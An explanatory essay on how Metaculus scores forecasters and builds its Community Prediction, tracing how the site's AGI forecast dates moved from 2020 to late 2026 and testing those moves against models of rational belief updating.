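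Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive, added a moral argument in *Why I Reject the Comparison of Metaculus to Prediction Markets* (2023). She wrote that markets exist to find a price and attract people seeking profit, while science attracts people seeking the truth. Bettors can only win what other bettors lose, and large stakes tempt them to manipulate the outcome. She described forecasting on Metaculus as mainly cooperative. That was a little generous, because later that year the site adopted a score that always sums to zero across participants.

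### Polls against markets

Dempsey also cited an experiment that the decision scientist Pavel Atanasov and colleagues published in 2017. In the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events, either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in a poll. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polled forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for the crowd's usual over- or underconfidence. The polls did best when the outcome was months away, and the two methods were about equally accurate in the last few weeks of a question.

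The market in that experiment was a double auction, in which a buyer has to find a seller. Robin Hanson had designed an alternative with an automated trader that always quotes a price, so that a market with few people can still work. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs using more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Hanson's design was more accurate, especially on questions with little trading.

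They then compared Hanson's kind of market with team polls in the tournament's fourth season. Each method had one group of elite forecasters, picked from the top 2% in earlier seasons, and one group of ordinary forecasters about three times as large. The small elite groups were clearly more accurate under both methods. The difference in accuracy between the markets and the polls was too small to distinguish from chance.

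Metaculus probably loses nothing by running a poll instead of a market, but these results don't show that its own poll is better. The winning polls of 2017 put forecasters in teams and gave more weight to those with good records, while the Community Prediction does neither. Choosing the right forecasters also mattered more than choosing the method, and Metaculus lets anyone join.

### The logarithmic score

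Suppose a forecaster gave probabilities of 80%, 60% and 90% to three unrelated events, and all three happened. The forecaster's probability for the whole run was 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432. It is natural to rank people by this number, since the best forecaster is the one who gave the highest probability to what actually happened. But after a few hundred questions everyone's product is close to zero. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that each question contributes a score of its own:

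log score = ln p

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and ln is the natural logarithm. The three forecasts score −0.22, −0.51 and −0.11. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and the score falls without limit as p approaches zero.

A scoring rule is proper if people expect to score best by stating their true belief. Many simple rules are not proper. For example, a rule that set the score equal to p, the probability given to the outcome that happened, would reward exaggeration. In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who knows that a fair die lands on six one time in six would expect a score of 0.72 under this rule for giving a six a 17% chance, and 0.80 for giving it 5%. Saying 0% would raise the expected score to 0.83.

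For the log score, let q be what the forecaster believes and p what the forecaster types in. Then:

expected score = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

slope as p changes = q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p)

The slope is positive when p is below q, zero when p equals q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster gives the honest answer, q. Giving p instead lowers the expected score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

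The Brier score is also proper, but Metaculus chose the log score because it is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% and above 90%, where the site's most consequential questions tend to be. If a disaster happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% so that no one can lose an infinite number of points.

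### Baseline and Peer scores

Raw log scores on yes-or-no questions are never positive, and users found that confusing. Metaculus therefore reports two rescaled versions. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% guess:

Baseline = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

A 50% forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the right answer would score 100, and a 0.1% forecast for an event that happens scores −897. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects to score 28 by forecasting 80%, 21 by forecasting 90% and −34 by forecasting 99%.

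These points have an exact equivalent in money. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) sets out the link between log scores and Kelly betting, a rule for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible over many bets. A Kelly bettor offered even odds on an event with an 80% chance stakes 60% of the bankroll. Winning multiplies the bankroll by 1.6, and losing multiplies it by 0.4. The base-2 logarithms of those two numbers, multiplied by 100, are +68 and −132, the same as the Baseline scores of an 80% forecast.

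The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

Peer = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p for all the others)

Metaculus averages both scores over the life of the question, counting 0 for any time when the user had no forecast standing. Metaculus illustrates this with a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes". Alex says 80% throughout. Bailey says 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. On that day, Alex's Peer score is half of ln(0.8/0.6) + ln(0.8/0.2), times 100, or +83.7. One day is a fifth of the question's life, so it adds 16.7 to the total. Recomputing the whole example gives these figures:

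| | Baseline per day | Baseline total | Peer, day 1 | Peer, days 2 and 3 (each) | Peer, days 4 and 5 (each) | Peer total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, 80% | +13.6 | +68 | +5.8 | +16.7 | +27.7 | +95 |
| Bailey, 60% | +5.3 | +16 | −5.8 | +8.1 | 0 | +10 |
| Cedar, 20% | −26.4 | −106 | 0 | −24.8 | −27.7 | −105 |

The Peer figures match those on the site, apart from rounding, but Cedar's Baseline figures don't. The FAQ gives −17 a day and −68 in total, while the formula gives −26.4 and −106. The site's separate page on scores correctly gives −132 for a full question, a fifth of which is −26.4. The wrong figure may come from reversing the sign of Alex's +68 and dividing it by Cedar's four days. The error is only in a help page, but anyone learning the system from this example would underestimate the penalty for a confident mistake.

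Peer totals always sum to zero, so a forecaster gains when others do badly. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, describes how this kind of reward can work against the accuracy of the crowd. One of their examples is a user who opens puppet accounts and makes bad forecasts with them. If Alex had added two puppets at 1% on the second day, Alex's Peer score at that moment would have risen from +84 to +261. A commoner and less dishonest problem is that nobody gains points by sharing a useful fact in the comments. Aguirre had worried in 2017 that the site's incentives worked against sharing, and the Peer score doesn't solve this. (Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind it.)

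Luck can also distort the rankings. When Metaculus tried ranking users by average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus now pads short records with zeros. Under the current rule in its *Medals FAQ*, if a user's forecasts add up to less time than 30 full questions, the site calculates their average as if they had covered 30.

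On a date question, such as the two on AGI, p is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date when the event happens, so someone whose curve peaks a month too early gets no credit for being close unless the curve is still high at the right date. Many users found this odd when Metaculus surveyed them, but the survey showed no clear preference for the alternative, and the site kept its rule. Metaculus also adds a small, uniform amount of probability across the whole range, so a forecaster who ruled out the true date loses at most 230 points.

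### Why an early answer earns little

If a question resolves before its planned close, Metaculus gives the remaining time a score of zero, a practice it calls truncation, so a user can be right from the first day and still get a small score.

Suppose an employee has a performance review this week, with a 20% chance of failing it and being fired immediately. If they pass, they still have a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast for "fired this year" is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the site averaged scores only over the time the question was open, a forecaster could cheat by predicting 99% this week, when the question can only close early with a "yes", and 5% from next week. If the employee is fired immediately, the cheat gets a nearly perfect score for a few days' forecasting. Otherwise, one bad week has little effect on the average for the year.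 The cheat's expected score is +68, compared with +36 for the honest forecaster.

With the zeros included, each week counts for 1/52 of the score whatever happens. The honest forecaster now expects +56 and the cheat +48. Truncation keeps the score proper, but it makes rewards very small when a question resolves long before its scheduled closing date.

### The points that came before

Until November 2023 the main reward was the Metaculus point. It added a log score to a set of imaginary bets against the other forecasters:

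points = a × log₂(p / 0.5) + b × (betting score)

a = 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30), and b = 30 log₂(1 + N/30)

N is the number of forecasters, so popular questions were worth more points. The formula was proper, but it could reward an uninformed guess whatever the outcome. Suppose 100 people all say 10%, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the subject says 40%. In the simplest version of the betting score, the newcomer wins 0.9 if the event happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. With a at about 77 and b at about 63, the newcomer's total is roughly 33 points if the event happens and 14 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 10%, saying 10% is still the better choice, with an expected 41 points against 16. But guessing takes no research, and a person can make a lot of guesses in an hour.

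*Mantic Monday*, a column on Alexander's blog, covered the resulting argument in 2021. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the rule encouraged honest probabilities, but complained that it gave people the wrong incentives when deciding whether to forecast and how much work to do first. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour researching one of them, whereas on a prediction market the careless guesser would lose money.

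Aguirre (2021), in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*, described the system and its shortcomings. According to Alexander's summary, Aguirre argued that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that a small average gain in points encourages them to do so, while careful forecasters still earn many more points per question. Alexander found this only partly reassuring. The argument was a fair defence of the system as a way to get good crowd forecasts, but it gave little support for treating the ranking as a measure of skill.

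The 2023 reform gave each of the two goals its own ranking. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* announced one ranking by total Baseline score, which still rewards volume, and another by Peer score, which doesn't. Metaculus conceded that the old mixture of goals had been hard to understand or interpret. It also began to phase out the Relative score, which compared each user with the Community Prediction. Most users had negative Relative scores because the Community Prediction is hard to beat, and many found that demoralising.

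### From many forecasts to one number

The Community Prediction takes four steps.

1. Keep the latest standing forecast from each person. Withdrawn forecasts drop out, and the default setting leaves out bots.
2. Number the forecasts from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1 and the newest is N.
3. Give the nth forecast a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. For a yes-or-no question, take the weighted median. For a date question, take the weighted average of everyone's probability curves and read the median date from the combined curve.

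With five forecasts, the weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 9.4. The newest forecast has 32% of the total and the oldest has 9%. (The example with Alex, Bailey and Cedar leaves the weights out. Once Bailey has gone, the site's table gives a Community Prediction of 50%, halfway between the other two. Strictly, Cedar's newer forecast outweighs Alex's, and the weighted median is 20%.)

The weights become much more lopsided as the crowd grows. About 1,900 people have forecast on Barnett's question about general AI. If all those forecasts were still standing, the total weight would be close to 2(√N − 1)e^√N, and the share belonging to the newest k people would be:

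1 − [(√(N − k) − 1) / (√N − 1)] × e^(√(N − k) − √N)

If all 1,900 forecasts count, the newest 59, about 3% of them, hold half the weight. The newest 190 hold 90%, and the oldest 950 together hold about two millionths. Even fewer people probably hold half the weight in practice, because some of the 1,900 must have withdrawn their forecasts. If only 400 forecasts were standing, 26 people would hold half.

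Metaculus deliberately gives recent forecasts more weight. By its own rule of thumb, about √N of N forecasters, or 44 of the 1,900 here, can change the date substantially, so the crowd's forecast can respond to news without waiting for a thousand people to log in. The drawback is that the date can also move because different people turned up, even if no earlier forecaster has changed their mind. If a podcast sends 60 enthusiastic listeners to the page in one week, they will have half the weight until others update. The figure of 1,900 counts everyone who has taken part, so it greatly overstates how many people are behind today's date.

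*Kairosis* (2024) proposes estimating when the pattern of forecasts on a question last changed and giving the most weight to forecasts made since then. This method did better than standard methods in the paper's tests. The Metaculus formula, by contrast, weights forecasts only by their order, so the newest 60 have the same influence whether they arrived yesterday or over the past two years.

When forecasts are combined by averaging their curves, as the site does for dates, the combined curve always scores at least as well as its members do on average (counting each member by weight). This is because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Suppose AGI arrives in a year to which one forecaster gave 10% and another gave 0.1%. An equal mix of the two gave that year about 5%, while the average of their log scores equals the score of someone who gave it 1%.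 Averaging does not correct an error that all the forecasters share.

Averaging also keeps disagreement visible. If half the weight belongs to forecasters who are sure AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2029, and half to forecasters who expect it between 2040 and 2060, the middle half of the combined curve will run from about 2028 to 2050, much wider than either group's own range. The median could land in the 2030s, which neither group considers likely.

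### The retired Metaculus Prediction

For years the site also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and adjusted their forecasts for past miscalibration. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports scores of 0.122 and 0.127, respectively, across all questions, with larger differences in some categories, including AI.

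A forecast's expected Brier score rises by the square of its distance from the true probability. A gap of 0.001 is therefore the expected difference between a forecast that gives the true probability and one that is about three percentage points off, and a gap of 0.005 corresponds to about seven points. Such an advantage would be worth having if it were reliable, but a gap of 0.001 in a single year could easily be chance.

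Metaculus retired the second number in November 2024, though users can still look it up in the Aggregation Explorer. The small gain is surprising, since Atanasov and colleagues report that weighting by past accuracy consistently improves on plain averages. One possible reason is that the Community Prediction already gives more weight to recent forecasts, which may come largely from the site's more active and skilful users.

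The retirement removed the only headline number for AGI that took account of forecasters' past accuracy. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, but Alexander had suggested in 2021 that Metaculus could ask the best short-term forecasters about distant questions, which he thought might be better than nothing.

### A question that closes in 2199

Barnett's question runs from August 2020 to December 2199, or 179.3 years, unless it resolves sooner. Anthony's question about weak AGI runs for 180 years. The scoring rules work very differently on questions that can stay open this long than on a question about next month's inflation figures.

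Forecasters get no score on an AGI question until it resolves, so someone who has been badly wrong since 2020 has not yet lost a point. Forecasters learn from regular scores when they are overconfident, and others use those scores to judge whom to trust.

Even an accurate forecast on the general AI question will earn few points. In late 2026 the Community Prediction was April 15, 2030. If that is right, the question will have been open for 9.6 years, or 5.4% of its planned life, and the other 94.6% will be scored as zero. That would reduce the best possible Baseline score on a date question from +183 to about +10. Someone who joined in December 2026 could earn at most 1.9% of a full score, or about 3 points, which a user could also get from one decent forecast on an ordinary question.

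Metaculus assigns questions to medal periods by their scheduled closing dates, and a question that ends early stays in its original period. The AGI questions can therefore only count towards a medal for a period that ends in December 2199 or later.

The time limit on stale forecasts also grows with a question's length. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the user renews it. That is three days for a one-month question but 18 years for these two, so a forecast from December 2026 would stand until late 2044. Users can change the setting, and Metaculus revised the feature in June 2025, but the default is nearly useless here. The recency weights mostly make up for this, since an old forecast counts for almost nothing once a few hundred newer ones have arrived. They would fail only if people stopped updating, in which case the last 60 forecasters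 would keep half the weight for years, however old their forecasts were.

Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, because each day has a small fixed weight. But the scores do very little to reward effort on the AGI question. A week of research that would add 20 points to a person's score on an ordinary question would add about one point on the AGI question.

Metaculus' defenders can reply that few people forecast for the points anyway. Dempsey wrote that users care about their peers' respect and about influencing policy. The AGI questions are good evidence of this, since they offer some of the lowest point rewards on the site and Barnett's has still attracted about 1,900 people. Interest in the subject explains why they came, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully they thought. A person fascinated by AI may read every new paper before changing a forecast, or may move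 the slider after an exciting demonstration and never come back. Readers can't yet distinguish these two people by their scores.

### Rewarding a forecast before the answer is known

A market doesn't easily solve this problem. *Scoring Rules*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, says that scoring people by profit has the drawback of discouraging long-term questions. Money in a bet can't earn a return elsewhere, and even if the market invests the stakes in shares, the gain from being right is small. Alexander calculated the returns on a 100-year bet. Shares growing at 5% a year would multiply the stake by 131, and correcting a 5% error in the market's price would raise that to 138. Finding shares that grow at 6% a year would multiply the stake by 339.

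Traders have one advantage over Metaculus users because they can sell. Someone who buys "AGI by 2030" at 20 cents can sell at a profit if the price reaches 50 cents, without waiting for AGI. A Metaculus user gets nothing when the crowd comes around to a forecast they made years earlier.

The simplest remedy is a question that stays open for less time. If a version of Barnett's question opened in January 2027, was due to close in January 2035, and resolved in April 2030, forecasters would receive 41% of a full score. The site would need a new question every few years, and each would treat all dates after its closing date as a single outcome, but the site could score forecasters within their careers.

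A short-term proxy question covers something that will be known within a year or two. It helps test AGI dates only if people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late would answer it differently. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2029 and another expects it in 2045 because robots are clumsy. Both may have predicted that AI would pass the multiple-choice exams by 2025, so isinlor's question couldn't have separated their views. A question on whether a robot will assemble the model Ferrari by 2028 could separate them, though a good score on it would show only that the forecaster understood robots in 2028.

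Metaculus has considered scoring people on the forecast they hold at a single moment, either when the crowd's number first becomes visible or after 10% of a question's life. People would then not have to keep updating their forecasts, but this doesn't suit the AGI questions. The first option would score people on the weak AGI question by their forecasts from its first two days in January 2020, and the second would score people on Barnett's question by their forecasts from the summer of 2038.

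The most ambitious proposal is reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock put forward in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters work on the same question without contact. Each person predicts the other group's median answer, and the organisers pay whoever comes closest, which they can do within weeks even if the question is about 2100. In theory, forecasters who know only that the other group is capable and trying hard can best predict its answer by weighing the evidence on the question. In a test on questions that resolved soon, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes.

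Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecast would be hard to do on Metaculus' main page, because everyone there can see the crowd's answer and copy it. The method also rewards people for hiding unusual opinions. An engineer with good private reasons to expect AGI two years earlier than everyone else does would score better by predicting the conventional date. If both groups share a bias, each will reward the other for it, and only settled outcomes, which the AGI questions don't have, would expose it.

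## How the forecast date of AGI has moved since 2020

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but people have recorded them since 2020, so we can see how they have changed. In February 2025, the median forecast for the general AI question was April 4, 2030. By the end of January 2026, it was November 2033. In late 2026, it was April 15, 2030, eleven days later than the median 21 months before.

The readings below come from Metaculus' own pages and from people who noted the numbers at the time. The fullest record for 2022 is a New Savanna blog post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), whose author checked the page repeatedly. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported the first big drop, and readers added older values in the comments. An AI news report from spring 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, has values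 for both questions. The values for the start and end of 2025 come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* stores a copy of the general question's page from February 2026. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

**Weak AGI question**

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Source |
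|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | about 20 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | – | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | Leong |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – | – | The Decoder |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | – | 354 | Leong |
| April 21, 2022 | January 30, 2032 | – | – | New Savanna |
| July 3, 2022 | March 21, 2029 | – | – | New Savanna |
| December 9, 2022 | October 30, 2027 | – | – | New Savanna |
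| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | 747 | The Decoder |
| February–March 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | 1,591 | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | February 7, 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 | 1,645 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| Early September 2025 | April 16, 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 | 1,675 | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 15, 2027 | March 2026 to March 2031 | about 1,700 | Metaculus |
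| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | – | about 1,700 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | about 1,700 | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | about 1,800 | Metaculus |

**General AI question**

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | mid-2057 | – | – | The Decoder |
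| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | – | The Decoder |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | – | Wiblin |
| February 2025 | April 4, 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | – | about 1,800 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 1,800 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | – | – | Wiblin |
| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | – | – | Longterm Wiki |
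| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | – | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | about 1,900 | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 | Metaculus |
| November–December 2026 | April 15, 2030 | – | about 1,900 | Metaculus |

The Decoder correctly reported that the weak question's date had come forward by about 25 years since early 2020, but the date moved in both directions during that time. It was already 2032 in August 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021, and then fell to 2026.

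### The plunge of 2022

In the second week of April 2022, the weak question's median fell by about six years, to 2036. Leong attributed this to recent papers. Six days later, when the date had reached 2033, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) named three developments: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which drew impressive pictures from written descriptions; Google's new language model, PaLM; and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. The Chinchilla paper argued that AI companies had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power.

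Alexander, who writes that blog, wasn't sure the news deserved such a reaction. Forecasters had halved the remaining time, from 20 years to about 10, in response to one batch of results, and he could think of four or five things as exciting in the previous decade. He also worried about an information cascade, in which people copy each other's conclusions without adding evidence. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had just written there that he expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. Alexander said he didn't know whether that sort of thing moves forecasts.

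ChatGPT and GPT-4 came too late to explain most of the fall. By July 3, 2022, almost five months before ChatGPT's release, the weak question's date had moved from October 2042 to March 2029. It was October 2027 nine days after the release, and January 2026 in spring 2023, when The Decoder credited recent language models for the change and mentioned GPT-4. About four-fifths of the 17-year fall had happened by July 2022.

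Commenters on Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, disagreed about when the forecast date on the general question began to move earlier. The essayist gwern noticed that the date had drifted later all through 2021 and then moved sharply earlier. The turn seemed to come in December 2021, before any of the famous papers. A commenter called dsj thought the data too noisy to pick out a month, and saw one steep step in early 2022 with little trend after it. If something did happen around December, dsj's candidate was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step.

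Nobody had a good explanation for the drift in the forecast date in 2021. The forum user gwern remembered that year as full of evidence that bigger models work better. In April 2022, another user, Greg Colbourn, wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4 announcement.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Wiblin's account of 2025, recorded at the end of January 2026, is also retrospective. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, had convinced many people in the AI world that AGI was close. People were then disappointed that skill at maths and coding didn't carry over to messier jobs such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models reason for longer, which costs money every time, and the models didn't learn on the job as a new employee does. Wiblin said he wasn't very confident in this reasoning,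 and he was describing the mood of the industry, not the comments of Metaculus forecasters.

Another possible explanation for the later date is that most of 2025 passed without AGI. When a date passes without AGI, the probability that a forecast had assigned to it has to shift to later dates.

For the weak question, the passing of time is enough to explain the whole shift to later dates. If the probability that the June 2025 forecast gave to the year up to June 2026 is removed and the rest is scaled up, the median becomes early 2029 (assuming that each quarter of the probability was spread evenly over its dates). The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, 16 months later than a year before but still earlier than this calculation gives, so forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about AI.

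This explanation doesn't work as well for the general question. Removing February to October 2025 from the forecast moves the median later by one to two years, depending on how one draws the curve between the quartiles. The median actually moved later by more than three years, so bad news or different forecasters would have to explain roughly half to two-thirds of the shift.

Wiblin later said that his explanation of the pessimism "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published". In a follow-up recorded in July 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he dated the change of mood to December 2025, after programmers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had found that they could leave it to work alone on a substantial project. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic then soared. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling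 every four months, down from seven. He also now thought that longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed, which removed one reason for the earlier pessimism.

If this is what brought the Metaculus dates forward, the site's users were slow to react. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked a group of prominent AI forecasters, and all those who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. On Metaculus, the date for the general question moved slightly earlier by March, then later again, to February 2033, by June. The weak question was at that point at its latest date since 2022. The big move came in the second half of the year.

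There is little direct evidence of what the forecasters were thinking by then, but the general question's list of key factors in late 2026 included a November 10 blog post headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The list also included the suggestion that the act of forecasting changes the forecast.

The median forecast is back at April 2030, where it was in February 2025. This is quite a large move toward earlier dates, because the passage of time alone would have pushed the median to 2033 or 2034.

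### New people or changed minds

In April 2022 Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's first post, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with earlier dates had joined. Halperin wrote that either would be informative in a real-money market, but that on a forecasting site a shift caused by new forecasters could just reflect a change in who was answering. The number of forecasters on the weak question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

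The 70 newcomers could have caused most of the six-year drop in the median. If everyone counted equally, nobody else changed their forecast, and all 70 were certain of an early date, the median would fall to the date by which the earlier forecasters had put 38% of their probability. If the earlier forecasters had given 25% by 2032 and 50% by 2042, that date is about 2037, so the newcomers alone would explain five of the six years. Under Metaculus' present recency weights, the newest 70 of 354 forecasters hold 88% of the total weight, so the newcomers could have set the headline date almost by themselves.

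New Savanna's notes suggest that readers sent to the page by Alexander's popular blog moved the forecast. At about 2 p.m. on April 19, the day after his post, the weak question's date was November 2032. At 4:42 p.m. it was June 14, 2032, and by 5:34 the next morning it was February 6, 2032. It is hard to think of AI news that would justify moving the date nine months earlier overnight.

The early swings are even less reliable because there were only about 20 forecasters in early 2020, and in a group that small, a couple of new ones can shift the median by years.

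The number of forecasters is less helpful for explaining recent moves. Around 300 people joined the general question between February and October 2025, while its date moved from 2030 to 2033. Fewer than 100 joined between June and December 2026, when the date moved almost three years earlier. This suggests that existing forecasters did more of the updating in 2026. But the newest 100 of 1,900 forecasts can have about 70% of the weight, so confirming this would require the individual forecasts.

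### How a rational forecast moves

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. After the first toss, the probability will be either 50% or 0%. These are equally likely, so its expected value is 25%, the same as the current forecast. A series whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

A forecaster who updates rationally on evidence (a "Bayesian") should say 40% today if they expect, on average, to say 40% next month. FutureSearch's article makes this point about AGI dates, but its author partly admits to breaking the rule, having felt able to guess the direction of the next update.

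Rational forecasters shouldn't expect their probability for a fixed event, such as "AGI before 2035", to rise or fall on average, but they can expect their median date to move. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to 2030 and 40% to 2060, and will learn the correct date tomorrow. The median today is 2030. Tomorrow it will be 2030 with 60% probability and 2060 with 40%, so its expected value is 2042, 12 years later than today's median. A drifting median is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks.

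Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked people to predict what date top forecasters would give for AGI on that day. It opened before Barnett's question existed, so it presumably refers to the weak AGI question. The 81 participants gave a median of May 2035, with the middle half of their forecasts between May 2031 and October 2040. The answer was June 2030. When the question closed on April 26, 2022, the public forecast on the weak question had already been in early 2032 for several days. Copying that date would have been closer than the median, although some of the 81 had probably not come back to update their forecasts.

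### Measuring excess movement

A single move of a rational forecast can go either way, but there is a limit to how much moving it should do overall. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test. For a probability p they define:

movement = the sum of (next p − current p)² over all the changes

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

The expected movement in a rational forecaster's beliefs over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, so people should change their minds a lot only if they are learning a lot.

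In the coin example the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability goes from 25% to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and the movement is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals:

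(2 × current p − 1) × (current p − next p)

The forecaster already knows the value of the first bracket, and the second averages zero by the martingale property. Excess movement therefore means that a forecast tends to move back towards 50% after leaving it.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

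Applying this to Metaculus requires a fixed event, such as general AI arriving by mid-April 2030. The medians and quartiles imply that the probability of this was roughly 50% in February 2025, 33% in late October 2025, 32% in June 2026, 45% at the next reading and 50% in late 2026. The movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.17² + 0.01² + 0.13² + 0.05², or about 0.05. Uncertainty was 0.25 at both the start and the end, so all of the movement is excess.

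But 0.05 is small. A rational forecast that starts at 50% moves by 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known, and some move far more. Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their numerical work suggests that the true 5% cutoff is nearer 1.31. The forecast on the general question would have to repeat its round trip 27 times to reach 1.31. More frequent readings would add some movement, but not nearly enough to reach that figure.

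A single path is even less useful for showing that forecasters move too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they commit a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe raises their chances slightly, so an observer's forecast rises slowly for months. This is rational because a gaffe would have reduced it to zero. AGI forecasts have the same structure in reverse. Each month without an AGI announcement makes "AGI by 2030" slightly less likely, while one announcement would raise the forecast to 100%.

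The limit on how far an expected date can rationally move also depends on how spread out the possible dates are. A small change in the chance that AGI takes until 2190 can move the average by years. This mathematics describes one person's beliefs, so a crowd whose members come and go can show excess movement even if every member is rational.

### Slow correction or surprising news

Metaculus users may have started with dates that were much too late and have been correcting them in steps. If so, they could have predicted in 2022 that the forecast would next move earlier, and could have made the full correction at once.

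In March 2023, Gabe M, a commenter on Leong's second post, fitted a straight line to the general question's forecast history. The forecast date was moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, a rate at which it would match the current date on October 9, 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the dates would match on October 31, 2023. In fact, the forecast date moved earlier by only about 18 months over the next two years, and then moved later by more than three years. If the earlier shift was a correction, it was mostly over by the time the trend was clear enough to extrapolate.

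The other reading is that AI progress in 2022 was surprising and forecasters responded properly. The martingale property gives a rough measure of how surprising it would have to be. If a rational forecaster gives an event probability p, the chance of ever raising that to 50% is at most 2p, because otherwise the later forecasts would average more than p. In early 2022 the general question's median was 2057. If the crowd then gave a 10% probability to arrival before October 2031, the chance of that probability reaching 50%, as it did within about a year, was at most 20%. That would be a big surprise, but it wouldn't prove that anything was wrong with the earlier forecast. If the crowd gave it only 2%, the chance was at most 4%, and the case for bias would be much stronger.

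The slow-correction reading has better support in 2025 and 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated the pace of progress. In hindsight, then, Metaculus users were wrong for much of 2025 to move the general question's date later by more than the passing of time required. They also took until the second half of 2026 to make a change that other forecasters had begun by April.

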